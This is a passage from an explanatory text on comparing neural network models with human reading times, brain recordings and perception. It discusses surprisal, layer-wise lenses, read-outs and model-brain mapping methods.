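If a model gives "play" a probability of 0.5 after "The children went outside to", the surprisal of "play" is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If "sleep" has a probability of 0.01, its surprisal is 4.61 nats. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers usually add up their surprisals. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 give 2.30 + 0.69, or about 3.00 nats, which is the surprisal of a word with a probability of 0.05.

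Surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, holds that the time needed to process a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. If each nat of surprisal added 4 milliseconds, people would spend about 16 milliseconds longer on "sleep" than on "play". *The Depth of a Prediction* cites Shain and colleagues (2024), who found this linear relationship in more than 2.2 million data points from six English data sets.

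Surprisal theory concerns the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers use a language model's probabilities instead. According to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), researchers now often treat the theory and these probabilities as the same thing. The distinction matters when a prediction fails. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people first take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". Earlier work found that surprisal from neural models underestimated how hard such garden-path sentences are to read. Either the theory is incomplete or the models' probabilities differ from people's. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from some neural language models can explain this difficulty. If so, the earlier failures do not refute the theory, but the result does not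 establish that people's expectations match the successful models' probabilities.

### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

A prompted answer also comes from the model's next-token probabilities, because the model uses them to choose each token of its answer. To measure a sentence's probability directly, a researcher gives the model the sentence itself. A prompt usually adds a question about the sentence, and the two methods can then give opposite results.

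In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" from the same sentence with "is". After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.03 (surprisals of 1.20 and 3.51 nats), so it favours the grammatical verb by a factor of ten. When the researcher asks whether each sentence is grammatical, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so it answers "yes" to both. The researcher would therefore find that the model distinguishes the sentences if they compared the verb probabilities, but not if they compared the answers.

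Shah and colleagues list a tendency to say "yes" among the biases that can make a model seem more human-like than it is. If 80 of 100 test sentences are acceptable, a model that always says "yes" scores 80 per cent. They also cite researchers who doubt whether asking a model to judge grammaticality measures the ability it is meant to, especially in smaller models.

Direct measurement can also mislead. In a digit matrix whose correct completion is 1 2 4, the string 4 4 4 might have a lower surprisal because repeated digits are easy to predict, even if the model would choose 1 2 4 when asked to solve the puzzle. Which method is better depends on the human data. The surprisal of "is" after "cabinet" corresponds naturally to the time readers spend on that word, while the prompted answer is closer to a person's considered judgement of the sentence.

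### Probabilities from earlier layers

Surprisal normally comes from the final layer. The model multiplies that layer's vector by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same last step to an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

p_l = softmax(LayerNorm(h_l) · W)

Here h_l is the vector at layer l, W is the output matrix, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

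The effect also appears in a toy model with a three-word vocabulary and no rescaling step. The score of "play" is twice the first number in the vector, the score of "sleep" is twice the second, and the score of "sing" is the sum of the two numbers. If a middle layer's vector is (0.5, 0.5), all three scores are 1, so each word has a probability of 1/3 and a surprisal of 1.10. If the final vector is (1.5, 0.5), the scores are 3, 1 and 2. The probability of "sleep" falls to 0.09 and its surprisal rises to 2.41.

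Earlier layers may represent information in a different format from the one the output matrix was trained to decode. The tuned lens therefore adds a linear transformation for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final predictions. This training uses no human data, but the transformation is still a fitted addition to the network.

Kuribayashi and colleagues used both lenses in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. Their preprint covers 21 open models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. The human data include gaze durations, self-paced reading (people press a button to see each word) and the Maze task (people choose which of two words continues the sentence). They also include the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

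For every layer, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the human measure from the length, frequency and surprisal of the current word and the two words before it. They then removed the current word's surprisal and recorded how much the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, fell. The table shows this drop for four data sets, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models. Each column covers a fifth of the layers. The read-out is the logit lens.

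| Human measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration (Dundee corpus) | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading (Natural Stories) | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze (Natural Stories) | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400 (Federmeier and colleagues, 2007) | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

Earlier layers did better for the two faster measures, and later layers for the Maze task and this N400 data set. The self-paced reading and Maze data come from the same stories, so different texts cannot explain why their best layers differ. When Kuribayashi and colleagues took the best layer of each model, larger models generally fitted the human data at least as well as smaller ones, but they still did worse on the Maze data from Natural Stories.

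They suggest that early layers resemble readers because these layers use less context. Surprisal from early layers correlates more strongly with surprisal from a model that sees only the previous word, while later layers come closer to the predictions of the most accurate model. The early layers also helped most with long and rare words.

The pattern has exceptions. In one set of self-paced reading data, the later layers fit best. For N400 data from the UCL corpus, the choice of lens reversed the result. With the logit lens, the first fifth of the layers scored 57.5 and the last fifth 32.3, but with the tuned lens they scored 11.3 and 37.1. In tests on 13 languages, the final layer was rarely the best, but the best layers tended to be later than in the main English results. Larger models still did worse in several of these languages.

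The study chose and scored the best layer on the same data. The researchers partly address this by counting how many internal layers of the large models beat the best final-layer score in the same family. Typically about 80 per cent did in the reading data they examined, so the result does not depend on a single layer scoring well by chance. They did not test whether a layer chosen on some texts would do better on others.

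Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, ran this test with 12 newer models and people who read 12 short texts in English as a second language, analysing readers with large and small vocabularies separately. They chose a layer using 11 texts, predicted the gaze durations for the twelfth, and repeated this until each text had been the test. The chosen layer predicted gaze durations better than the final one in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the largest improvement cut the average error by only about 2.5 per cent. This was for low-vocabulary readers and Llama 3.1 70B, where the error on a logarithmic scale was 0.0896 without surprisal, 0.0889 with the final layer's surprisal and 0.0867 with the chosen layer's.

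A large difference in surprisal can barely change the predicted reading time. For the word "improves", Llama's final layer gave a surprisal of 1.57 and the chosen layer gave 8.87, but both regressions predicted a gaze duration of about 354 milliseconds. Readers took about 279 milliseconds. Word length and frequency determined most of the prediction.

Hayakawa and Saggion also found that the best depth varies with the reader. In 10 of the 12 models, predictive power for the first pass over a word lay slightly deeper for readers with small vocabularies. They suggest that these readers may rely on context earlier, but they warn against equating layers with stages of human thought.

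A researcher could also use the whole path of a prediction through the network. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo calculate a word's resolution depth, the average position at which its surprisal changes, on a scale from 0 (input) to 1 (output). Suppose two words both end with a surprisal of 2 in a four-layer model. From input to output, the first word's surprisal is 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2, and the second's is 8, 8, 8, 4 and 2. Their resolution depths are 0.21 and 0.71.

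The researchers tested this measure with ten models and 81,957 words from eight collections of English reading data. Readers spent longer on words that resolved late, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that resolved early. Resolution depth improved predictions on held-out texts even when the regression already included the best single layer, chosen within the training data. The gain was only about 2 per cent of the gain from ordinary surprisal, and it varied between collections. When the researchers treated the eight collections as a sample of possible ones, they could not distinguish the average gain from zero.

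The choice of lens also matters here. With the logit lens, the gain almost disappeared when the input layer was excluded. The tuned lenses were the publicly released ones, which their developers have since described as severely undertrained.

### Activations or a single probability

Surprisal reduces a whole layer to one number for each word. Tsipidi and colleagues asked whether the full vector predicts reading times better. They used mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 activations per vector, and fitted a separate linear regression for each layer and type of read-out. The table shows how much each type of read-out reduced the mean squared error (in squared milliseconds) for 84 English readers, compared with a regression on basic word properties. The layer is in brackets.

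| Reading measure | Ordinary surprisal | Best layer, activations | Best layer, logit-lens surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 (layer 2) | 2.3 (layer 24) |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 (layer 2) | 41.3 (layer 24) |
| Total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 (layer 2) | 298.9 (layer 24) |

For the same model, readers and words, the second layer matched the readers best when the read-out was activations, but the last layer matched them best when it was logit-lens surprisal. Tsipidi and colleagues point out that the difference may partly reflect what a linear regression can extract from raw vectors compared with vectors that have already gone through the output step.

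These comparisons favour the activations somewhat, because the table reports the best of 24 layers, while ordinary surprisal involves no such choice. The activations also did not do better in every language, and for Turkish readers they predicted first fixations worse than the basic word properties did. The researchers compared their results with shuffled reading times but did not have the computing resources to test untrained networks. The missing test matters because *The Depth of a Prediction* reports that Lin and colleagues (2026) found that untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of the fit of such vectors.

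### Middle layers and brain recordings

In the best-known result for brain recordings, the middle layers of the network predict the recordings best. Caucheteux and King analysed existing recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences, made with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of neural activity millisecond by millisecond. They trained 36 transformers with 4 to 12 layers on the same Wikipedia text and used penalised regression to predict the recordings from each layer.

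In every network, the scores rose towards the middle layers and then fell. In the layers between half and three-quarters of the way through, correlations averaged 0.011 higher than the output layer's for fMRI and 0.003 higher for MEG. They averaged 0.031 higher than the input layer's for fMRI and 0.009 higher for MEG. These differences look tiny because the recordings were very noisy. In a separate analysis, a middle layer reached 0.048 for fMRI, and predictions from other people's brains reached 0.060. Untrained networks scored 0.019, so some of the match did not depend on learning.

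The pattern has also appeared with newer models and more natural language. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that alignment peaked at intermediate layers in three language models, both when people spoke and when they listened. In the primary auditory cortex, however, alignment during listening rose again near the output layers.

In an October 2026 study, Marquardt and colleagues found a different pattern for individual words. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, with a single participant who read for about 51 hours. Stories and articles appeared one word at a time, giving almost 250,000 word presentations. For each of the 33 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a decoder to match the half second of EEG after each word with that word's vector in the layer. Layer 0 is the input layer, whose vectors depend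 only on the word, not on its context.

A decoder's score was how often the right word was among its ten best candidates, minus the rate expected by chance. The candidates came from the same stretch of text, usually 250 to 300 different words, so recognising the topic did not help. The score was 10.1 percentage points at layer 0, rose to 11.8 at layer 1 and then declined to 7.6 at the last layer. A second type of decoder, which could also use the EEG from earlier words, scored 9.7 at layer 0, 16.8 at layer 2 and 10.4 at the last layer. Part of its advantage came from information about a word's position in the text rather than from the EEG.

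To measure what the decoders had picked up about the passage, the researchers swapped each prediction for that of another random word in the same run and tested whether it still helped to find the right word among candidates from many passages. For the decoder that saw only half a second of EEG, the gain from the swapped predictions grew from 1.0 point at layer 0 to 7.2 at the last layer. Deeper layers thus made the passage easier to recognise but the word harder. Rare words did best at intermediate layers, where their score for the decoder with access to earlier EEG reached 12.6 points at layer 8, up from 3.3 at layer 0.

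The passage effect was much larger than a decoder could get from identifying words alone. Words in the same passage have similar vectors, so passages could help a decoder even if the EEG held no information about context. But a simulated decoder that identified words as well as the real one and had no other information gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points from passages at the layers above 0, against 3.8 to 7.2 for the real one. Most of the effect also followed the text rather than the fit of the EEG cap on a particular day. When the researchers swapped in predictions from nearby passages, those recorded in a different session kept about three-quarters of the benefit of those recorded in the same session.

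These results come from one person. The absolute scores are biased upward because the researchers chose when to stop training using the same data they used for scoring, but the decline with depth was similar across five divisions of the data. In an earlier study, the team used layer 20 because they assumed a fairly deep layer would suit the task. In the new test, that layer scored 14.0 with the second type of decoder, compared with 16.8 at the best layer.

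### A fact about the brain or about the model

Middle layers may predict brain recordings well because the brain processes language in a similar way, or because those layers contain many kinds of information useful for predicting almost anything. Suppose the first layer mainly identifies the current word, the last mainly predicts the next one, and a middle layer contains word identity, syntax and topic. The middle layer would best predict any brain region whose responses depend on all three, even if that region computed them differently.

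Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, favour this second explanation. They found that the representations within a language model that were best at predicting future words were worse models of the brain than others. They argue that language models succeed at modelling the brain because they capture a wide variety of linguistic phenomena, not because the brain shares their objective of predicting the next word.

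Caucheteux and King had found that networks that predict words better also match the brain better (a correlation of 0.81 for the middle layers in fMRI). The two findings are compatible. Training to predict words may give the middle layers useful features, while the last layers specialise in prediction. Even in Caucheteux and King's data, the networks that predicted words best did not have the highest brain scores.

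Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, add that models trained for different objectives can develop similar representations. A good match between a model and a brain area is therefore weak evidence that the area shares the model's objective.

Removing one kind of information from a model tests the second explanation more directly. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removed several linguistic properties and measured how the match with brain recordings changed. Removing syntactic properties had the largest effect on the pattern across layers. The peak therefore depends partly on where the model stores syntactic information, and also on brain responses varying with syntax.

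Comparing several measurements using the same model and read-out can separate these contributions, which a single peak cannot do. The Maze task and self-paced reading favoured different layers for the same stories, and so did words and passages in the EEG data. The model's general-purpose features were the same in each pair, so the shift must come from the human measurements or from how the researchers scored them. The shift shows that the two measurements depend on different information, but it does not show that the brain computes that information in the order of the model's layers. A useful control would be to predict something unrelated to the brain, such as the topic or difficulty of a text, from every layer. If the same middle layers predicted it best, their advantage for brain recordings would need no explanation specific to the brain.

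## Whether the read-out is part of the model

Every score in a comparison depends on both the network and the read-out, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. How much this matters depends on what the read-out is. Researchers have argued or assumed that it is part of the model, a measuring device, an outside addition whose contribution is wrongly credited to the network, or a stand-in for neurons further along in the brain.

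### Two test cases

Two imaginary networks help to test these answers. The first has random, untrained weights. The researcher adds a strong read-out, a deep neural network with millions of fitted weights, and together they predict a brain region's responses to new images as well as the noise allows. This is possible because a random layer with enough units almost always gives different activations to different images, so it keeps the information the read-out needs. The read-out then learns the whole mapping from image to response.

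The other is an exact copy of the brain, except that someone has shuffled the order of its units. The connections moved with the units, so this scrambled copy sees and acts just as the original does. Suppose the region has 1,000 neurons and the researcher compares the first unit with the first neuron, the second with the second, and so on. On average, only one of the 1,000 pairs will be a true match, so the score will be low although nothing in the copy's processing is wrong. In a harsher version, the blended copy, the researcher can see only rotated activations, in which every number mixes all 1,000 neurons.

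Most neuroscientists would presumably call the copies excellent models of the brain and the random network a poor one. A view of the read-out that reverses this ranking needs a good explanation.

### The read-out as part of the model

The argument for counting the read-out as part of the model runs as follows:

1. A network by itself predicts no spike counts, blood responses or choices.
2. A test can support or refute only something that makes a prediction.
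3. A network with a read-out does make predictions.
4. Therefore the read-out is part of the model.

An exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* supports the claim that a network by itself predicts nothing measurable. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argued that networks explain almost no findings from psychology. In reply, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, noted that three of the cited papers contain human data, such as reaction times, that networks have no standardised way to predict. They expect to overcome this problem, but until someone supplies a read-out for reaction times, researchers cannot test a network against them.

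Golan, Taylor and colleagues, in another commentary on the article by Bowers and colleagues, prefer networks to verbal theories partly because a network is a fully specified computation that takes images as input. It can therefore make quantitative predictions for any image. Strictly, this advantage belongs to the network with its read-out, because the network alone specifies its own activations but not how many spikes a particular neuron will fire. Neither commentary discusses whether the read-out belongs to the model.

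The conclusion that the read-out is part of the model rests on a premise that is hard to accept, that everything needed for a prediction is part of the model. Predicting the voltage on an electrode also requires knowing the electrode's size and position and how the amplifier filters the signal, so by this premise the electrode would be part of the model of V4. The argument shows only that the score is for the network and read-out together. If the prediction fails, the network, the read-out or both may be at fault.

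The comparison with an electrode is imperfect, though. An electrode stays the same when the researcher replaces one network with another, so it cannot favour either, whereas fitted weights change with every network. Brain-Score treats one part of the read-out, the choice of layers, as part of the submission, but its benchmark fits the weights.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, make the read-out part of the definition of representation. Under their definition, a pattern of activations h represents a signal s whenever π(h) = s, where π is the read-out. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. On the usual causal view, the brain activity represents the rope that caused it. On their view, if the read-out is the person's report, the activity represents a snake. This gives them a simple account of errors, illusions and dreams.

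Their definition lets many patterns represent the same image. They could recover images almost perfectly from lower and middle layers of the network VGG19, even after adding so much noise that the activations correlated with the originals at only 0.3. But their read-out searched for the image whose activations in VGG19 best matched the noisy ones, so it ran the network again at every step. The definition specifies what someone can recover with a given read-out. It cannot rank networks by their likeness to the brain, because a stronger read-out makes any layer that responds differently to different images count as representing more.

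The two test cases show a weakness in the view that the read-out is part of the model. On that view, the random network with its strong read-out is as good a model as the scrambled copy with a read-out that restores the order. A defender can reply that researchers should also examine how the network and read-out together produce their predictions. For the random network, they would then have to ask whether anything in the brain resembles the read-out, because the predictions are due almost entirely to it.

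### The read-out as a measuring device

The case for treating the read-out as part of the measurement starts from comparisons between animals:

1. Two animals of the same species have different neurons, and experimenters record a different sample from each.
2. Researchers need a mapping to compare the animals, but they do not count it as part of either brain.
3. The mapping between a network and a brain does the same job.
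4. Therefore the read-out belongs to the measurement.

This view has support in the philosophy of explanation. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Craver and Kaplan proposed in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism that produces it. On their account, a model that only reproduces inputs and outputs does not explain the phenomenon. If the mapping had to match every unit to one particular neuron, even another animal's brain would not meet this requirement.

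In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) therefore revised the requirement and called the result 3M++. A model must be abstract, but detailed enough to run and produce the behaviour in question. Researchers must also map the model to a brain by the same principles they use to map one brain to another. Cao and Yamins argue that some deep networks meet these criteria as models of the ventral stream.

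Under the second criterion, a layer f_l(x) matches a region with responses r(x) if t(f_l(x)) ≈ r(x) for some transformation t in T, where T is the set of transformations researchers need to predict one animal's responses from another's. Only differences that no member of T can undo count against the network, because animals differ from one another in ways that members of T can undo.

In an invented example, a mapping that gives each neuron at most ten inputs predicts monkey B's neurons from monkey A's with a score of 0.80, and a mapping that may use every input scores 0.82. A network scores 0.55 with the first mapping and 0.80 with the second. The second mapping makes the network look almost as good as another monkey, but the extra inputs add 0.25 to the network's score and only 0.02 to the monkey's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues,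 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a method.

It is doubtful that a mapping from a network does the same job as a mapping between animals. Researchers calibrate a thermometer on something other than the patient, but they fit the mapping to the same neurons they use to score the network, although they test it on other images. In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins argue that networks optimised for a goal are not mere curve fits. That is a fair point about the network's own weights, which come from learning a task such as object recognition, but the weights of the mapping do come from fitting curves to neural data.

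A weighted sum can also change how much each of a layer's features contributes to the comparison. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a neuron behaves exactly like one of them. The regression gives that unit a weight of 1 and the other 99 a weight of 0, so the layer scores 1.00 even though 99 per cent of its variance is unrelated to the neuron. If the other recorded neurons all behave like the same unit, the layer still scores 1.00, although the region uses only one of the layer's 100 features.

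Experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, which Bowers and colleagues describe, suggest that this problem is real. The researchers trained networks on photographs with a small added patch of pixels whose position indicated the category, then compared the networks with recordings from macaque IT. With RSA, the score depended on the arrangement of the patches, and for some arrangements it equalled the score of networks trained on ordinary photographs. With linear regression, the score rose sharply whenever the test images contained the patches, whatever their arrangement.

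The network could infer the category from the patches, and IT responses differ between categories, so a regression could use the network's category information to predict IT responses. The network's arrangement of the categories relative to one another did not matter, because the fitted weights could compensate for any difference from IT. The regression results were unpublished when the article appeared.

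A measuring device should also treat all networks alike. Bowers and colleagues cite work by Elmoznino and Bonner, who found that layers whose activations vary in more directions predict visual cortex better, even after accounting for the layer's size and depth and how the network was trained. If this is only because the extra directions give the regression more features to fit with, the regression favours these layers for a reason other than their similarity to cortex. But cortical activity may itself vary in many directions, in which case these layers really are more like cortex.

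Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish tools from models. A tool, such as linear regression, is a means to an end and has no scientific interest in itself, while a model is a concrete instance of a theory. By this standard, the regression in an encoding model is a tool as long as nobody draws conclusions from its form. The regression becomes part of the theory once a researcher claims that IT holds object identity in a form that the next neurons can extract with a weighted sum.

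Wichmann and Geirhos call the boundary between tools and models blurry, and note that scientists' tendency to turn successful tools into theories helps to blur it. For example, scientists went from analysing data with Bayesian statistics to proposing that the brain uses Bayesian statistics too. Neuroscientists could do the same with linear read-outs, but the convenience of a weighted sum is not evidence that neurons use one.

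The measuring-device view handles the test cases better than the previous view. The random network fails because comparing two monkeys doesn't require a deep network with millions of weights. The scrambled copy passes because any comparison between animals requires at least reordering units. The blended copy passes only if T includes rotations, which depends on the region and has to be determined from animal data. But the view covers only neural data. When two people answer the same question, their answers can be compared without a mapping. A network with no output for the question needs a decision process, which a measuring device cannot supply.

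### The retina argument

A more sceptical view treats the read-out as a possible source of undeserved credit. Vila-Tomás and colleagues make the case with the retina:

1. A powerful enough read-out can perform a task from any activations that still contain the necessary information.
2. The retina contains the information needed for every visual task, yet it is not a good model of the rest of the visual system.
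3. So a layer's success with a powerful read-out does not show that the layer works like the brain.
4. Therefore good behaviour may be the work of what they call "a clever read-out that is not part of the model".

The premise about the retina is supported by a result from information theory that Pohl and colleagues cite, the data processing inequality. It implies that information about a feature cannot increase along a causal chain. Any information that later visual areas receive from the eyes about whether a picture shows a cat was therefore already in the retina.

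Later areas carry the information in a different form from the retina. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common photographs, half of them with a cat, and the retina responds differently to each. Its response has an entropy of 10 bits, of which 1 bit concerns the cat. Pohl and colleagues define specificity as the share of a response's variability that the feature accounts for, which here is 1/10. A later area that gives one response to every photograph with a cat and another to all the rest has a specificity of 1. A read-out without limits would score the two equally, because it could detect cats perfectly from either.

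The argument does not apply to every read-out, since a weighted sum of retinal responses cannot separate cats from dogs. If a weighted sum succeeds at a late layer and fails on the pixels, the layers in between must account for the difference. The table gives invented accuracies for telling new cats from new dogs, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Read-out | From the pixels | From a random network | From a trained network |
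|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 52% | 58% | 90% |
| Small neural network | 68% | 70% | 93% |
| Deep neural network | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The deep read-out gives the highest accuracy, but we learn nothing about the trained network from it because it does just as well from the pixels. With the weighted sum, training the network raises accuracy by 32 points. A researcher who reports only the last column cannot tell whether accuracy depends on the trained network.

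A linear read-out, like a nonlinear one, can be powerful when it reads from a very large random layer. Given enough random units and enough training images, a weighted sum of those units can approximate any continuous function of the image. Researchers therefore need controls with untrained networks even for linear read-outs, and have to repeat them for each layer size and amount of data.

Brain decoding raises the same question of what to credit to the read-out. Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss decoders that reconstruct the picture a person saw from their brain activity. Some of these decoders may output only natural-looking images, which makes the reconstructions more convincing. Some of the detail then comes from the decoder's built-in information about what photographs look like, so a convincing reconstruction does not show that the brain region encodes all of it.

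A read-out can also make a model look worse than it is, which deserves as much concern as a read-out that makes it look better. In the invented gratings example, the same activations looked human-like when read out with a classifier but not when read out with a distance measure.

If the retina argument ruled out every read-out, it would also rule out the scrambled copy, which scores badly until someone restores the order of its units. That takes only a list of which of the 1,000 units belongs to which neuron, which contains about 8,500 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. Such a list would not help the random network, because no reordering of its units matches the brain. The blended copy needs a rotation with 499,500 independent numbers, so a researcher who judged read-outs only by their number of weights would distrust it. The random network's strong read-out has millions of weights and would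 do as well from the pixels.

### The read-out as later neurons

The last view gives the read-out a place in the brain:

1. Neurons beyond a region use its activity to produce behaviour.
2. A model of behaviour must include a counterpart of this step.
3. The read-out is that counterpart.
4. Therefore the read-out is a claim about the brain, and it must be plausible.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain why the place of the read-out is partly a matter of choice. They call the processing that produces a region's activity the encoder, and the processing that uses this activity the decoder. Whether a step counts as encoding or decoding is, in their words, "in the eye of the beholder", because it depends on which region a researcher is studying.

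Suppose, simplifying greatly, that the path from picture to answer runs through V4 and IT:

answer = d(e₂(e₁(x)))

Here e₁ covers everything up to V4, e₂ the step from V4 to IT, and d the step from IT to the answer. Although the brain is the same, someone studying V4 would count both e₂ and d as the decoder, while someone studying IT would count e₂ as part of the encoder and only d as the decoder.

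This affects how complex a read-out may be. A weighted sum followed by a threshold might be a reasonable stand-in for d, while a plausible read-out from V4 would need additional nonlinear steps because the brain also applies such steps to V4's output. Even a deep read-out from the retina is plausible in this sense, since the visual cortex is such a read-out. But a researcher who attaches one to a model of the retina puts nearly all of vision in the read-out, which the comparison does not examine.

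A read-out corresponds to later processing in the brain only under certain conditions. A single neuron can compute a weighted sum only if it receives input from enough of the population. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also allow simple nonlinear rules, such as responding most strongly when the inputs come close to a preferred pattern. Other read-outs have no counterpart in the brain. Vila-Tomás and colleagues note that some studies of visual illusions convert a network's inner representation back into an image, which the human brain does not do. This method may still be useful for finding out what a layer contains.

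A brain region may also lie on only some of the paths from the eyes to behaviour. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, about a third of the possible connections between areas in the primate visual system exist, so signals can bypass a given region. A read-out from a single layer may have to make up for the lack of information that the brain gets from other regions. If the read-out fails, the layer may still be a good model of its region.

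A read-out can be a counterpart of later neurons only if the brain also uses the activity it reads, and showing this takes an intervention. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains that responded most strongly to a particular direction. The monkeys' reports of the motion they saw shifted towards that direction. A decoder that reads motion from this area could therefore correspond to later neurons that use the same activity.

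This view suits behavioural comparisons better than neural ones, because the neurons that an encoding model predicts do not read from the layer.

A deep read-out with millions of weights is implausible as a model of a single stage of later neurons. But a researcher could instead let the random network stand for an early stage and the read-out for most of the visual cortex. The two together might then be a good model, depending on whether the read-out's layers resemble the areas they stand for.

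The scrambled copy is as easy to read out as the original, because a neuron's total input does not depend on the order in which we list its inputs. The blended copy is harder to read out. If a later neuron reads just one of the original 1,000 neurons, with a weight of 1, the same read-out from the blended activations needs about 1,000 weights with a typical size of 0.03, half of them negative. But most cortical neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, and a neuron connects to only a small share of a region. A read-out with these limits would therefore do badly on the blended activations, which is reasonable, because no neuron in the original brain receives them.

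### Stating the link

In 1984 the vision scientist Davida Teller used the term linking propositions for the assumptions that connect brain activity with perception. Researchers often found neurons whose responses resembled some fact about perception and concluded that the neurons explained it. Teller argued that this conclusion needs a further premise, which researchers should state and test. She sorted such premises into five families. For Wichmann and Geirhos, linking propositions play the same role in models that aim at neural realism, connecting the model's parts to behaviour.

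Teller's identity propositions make the weakest assumptions about the read-out. If two stimuli produce identical states in the nervous system, they must look identical, so if they look different, the states must differ. Likewise, if a network layer gives exactly the same activations for two pictures, no read-out after that layer can tell them apart, however powerful it is. If people can easily tell the pictures apart, the layer has lost information that human vision keeps.

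Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study that did this by generating physically different images with practically the same activations at a chosen layer. People could still recognise the images matched at early layers, but those matched at later layers did not look alike to them. Golan and colleagues list such images among the severe tests that networks make possible. The study's result counts against the later layers and does not depend on fitted weights. It does require assuming some noise in the network, because the activations still differ slightly and a strong read-out could otherwise amplify those differences.

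Identity propositions can rule out a network, but they cannot show that a network that passes works like the brain. A layer does not fail the test by distinguishing two pictures that look the same to people, because a later stage of the brain, or a read-out, could discard the difference. Even a random network that keeps all images apart would therefore pass.

At the other end are analogy propositions, which explain a perceptual response by a neural one because the two look alike when plotted. Comparing a layer's contrast sensitivity curve with a human one is an argument of this kind, and it assumes that later processing preserves the pattern. Teller's work also led to the idea of a bridge locus, the place where neural activity first determines what a person perceives. The read-out location is the network's equivalent, so choosing the best-scoring layer amounts to choosing a bridge locus by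 its score.

The read-out can be partly inside the model and partly outside it, so a researcher can ask what each fitted quantity stands for.

| Fitted quantity | What it stands for | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Which unit goes with which recorded neuron | Where the electrodes happened to land | The measurement |
| Delay of the blood response | Physiology between the neurons and the scanner | The measurement |
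| Weights from a layer to a choice | Connections to the neurons that decide | The model of the brain |
| Extra weight on features that the network barely expresses | A correction to the network | A shortfall of the network |

A single regression weight can combine several of these. For example, trained networks matched human IT much better after Storrs and colleagues reweighted the networks' components. Part of this gain may come from correcting the measurement, if the voxels respond more to some features than the underlying neurons do, or from correcting the networks, if they give those features less prominence than IT does. The fit would produce the same weights either way, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as whether the same reweighting is needed to match recordings from single neurons.

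## Ways to fix the read-out on independent grounds

The evidence for a read-out must come from outside the comparison that will use it. Researchers can get this evidence by comparing animals with each other, by damaging the network, or by testing a specific hypothesis about which visual areas the brain reads. They have also trained networks to match the brain directly, so that the networks need no added mapping.

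### Calibrating the mapping between animals

Thobani and colleagues choose the mapping by comparing animals. Their inter-animal transform class (IATC) is the strictest set of functions that maps one subject's responses in a brain area to another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is contained within the other and smaller, as the set of one-to-one matches is within the set of weighted sums.

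Nobody can search every possible set of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared familiar mapping classes and some new ones:

1. They fitted each candidate to predict one subject's responses from another subject's responses in the same area, and tested it on other stimuli.
2. They applied the candidate to different areas, where a strict enough mapping should predict less well.
3. They combined the two results in a measure of specificity.
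4. They used the best candidate in both directions between a network and a brain, as they would between two brains.

Their measure of specificity is the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between one subject's responses in an area and other subjects' responses in the same area, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses in other areas. Both are high if the mapping predicts poorly. For example, a strict mapping might give a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, for a score of 0.13. A moderate one might give 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of 0.60, and a very flexible one 0.15 and 0.25, for a score of 0.40. The strict mapping loses points because it makes the same area look different across subjects, and the flexible one because it makes different areas look alike.

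The team applied this procedure to three populations.

| Population | Data | Most accurate mapping between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one network, trained from different random starting weights | Responses to 10,000 photographs | A mapping that undoes and reapplies the activation function |
| 31 mice, six visual areas | Responses to 118 stimuli, averaged over 50 showings | An approximate version of the same mapping |
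| People in the Natural Scenes Dataset, seven visual areas | fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs | Ridge regression, with the approximate mapping close behind |

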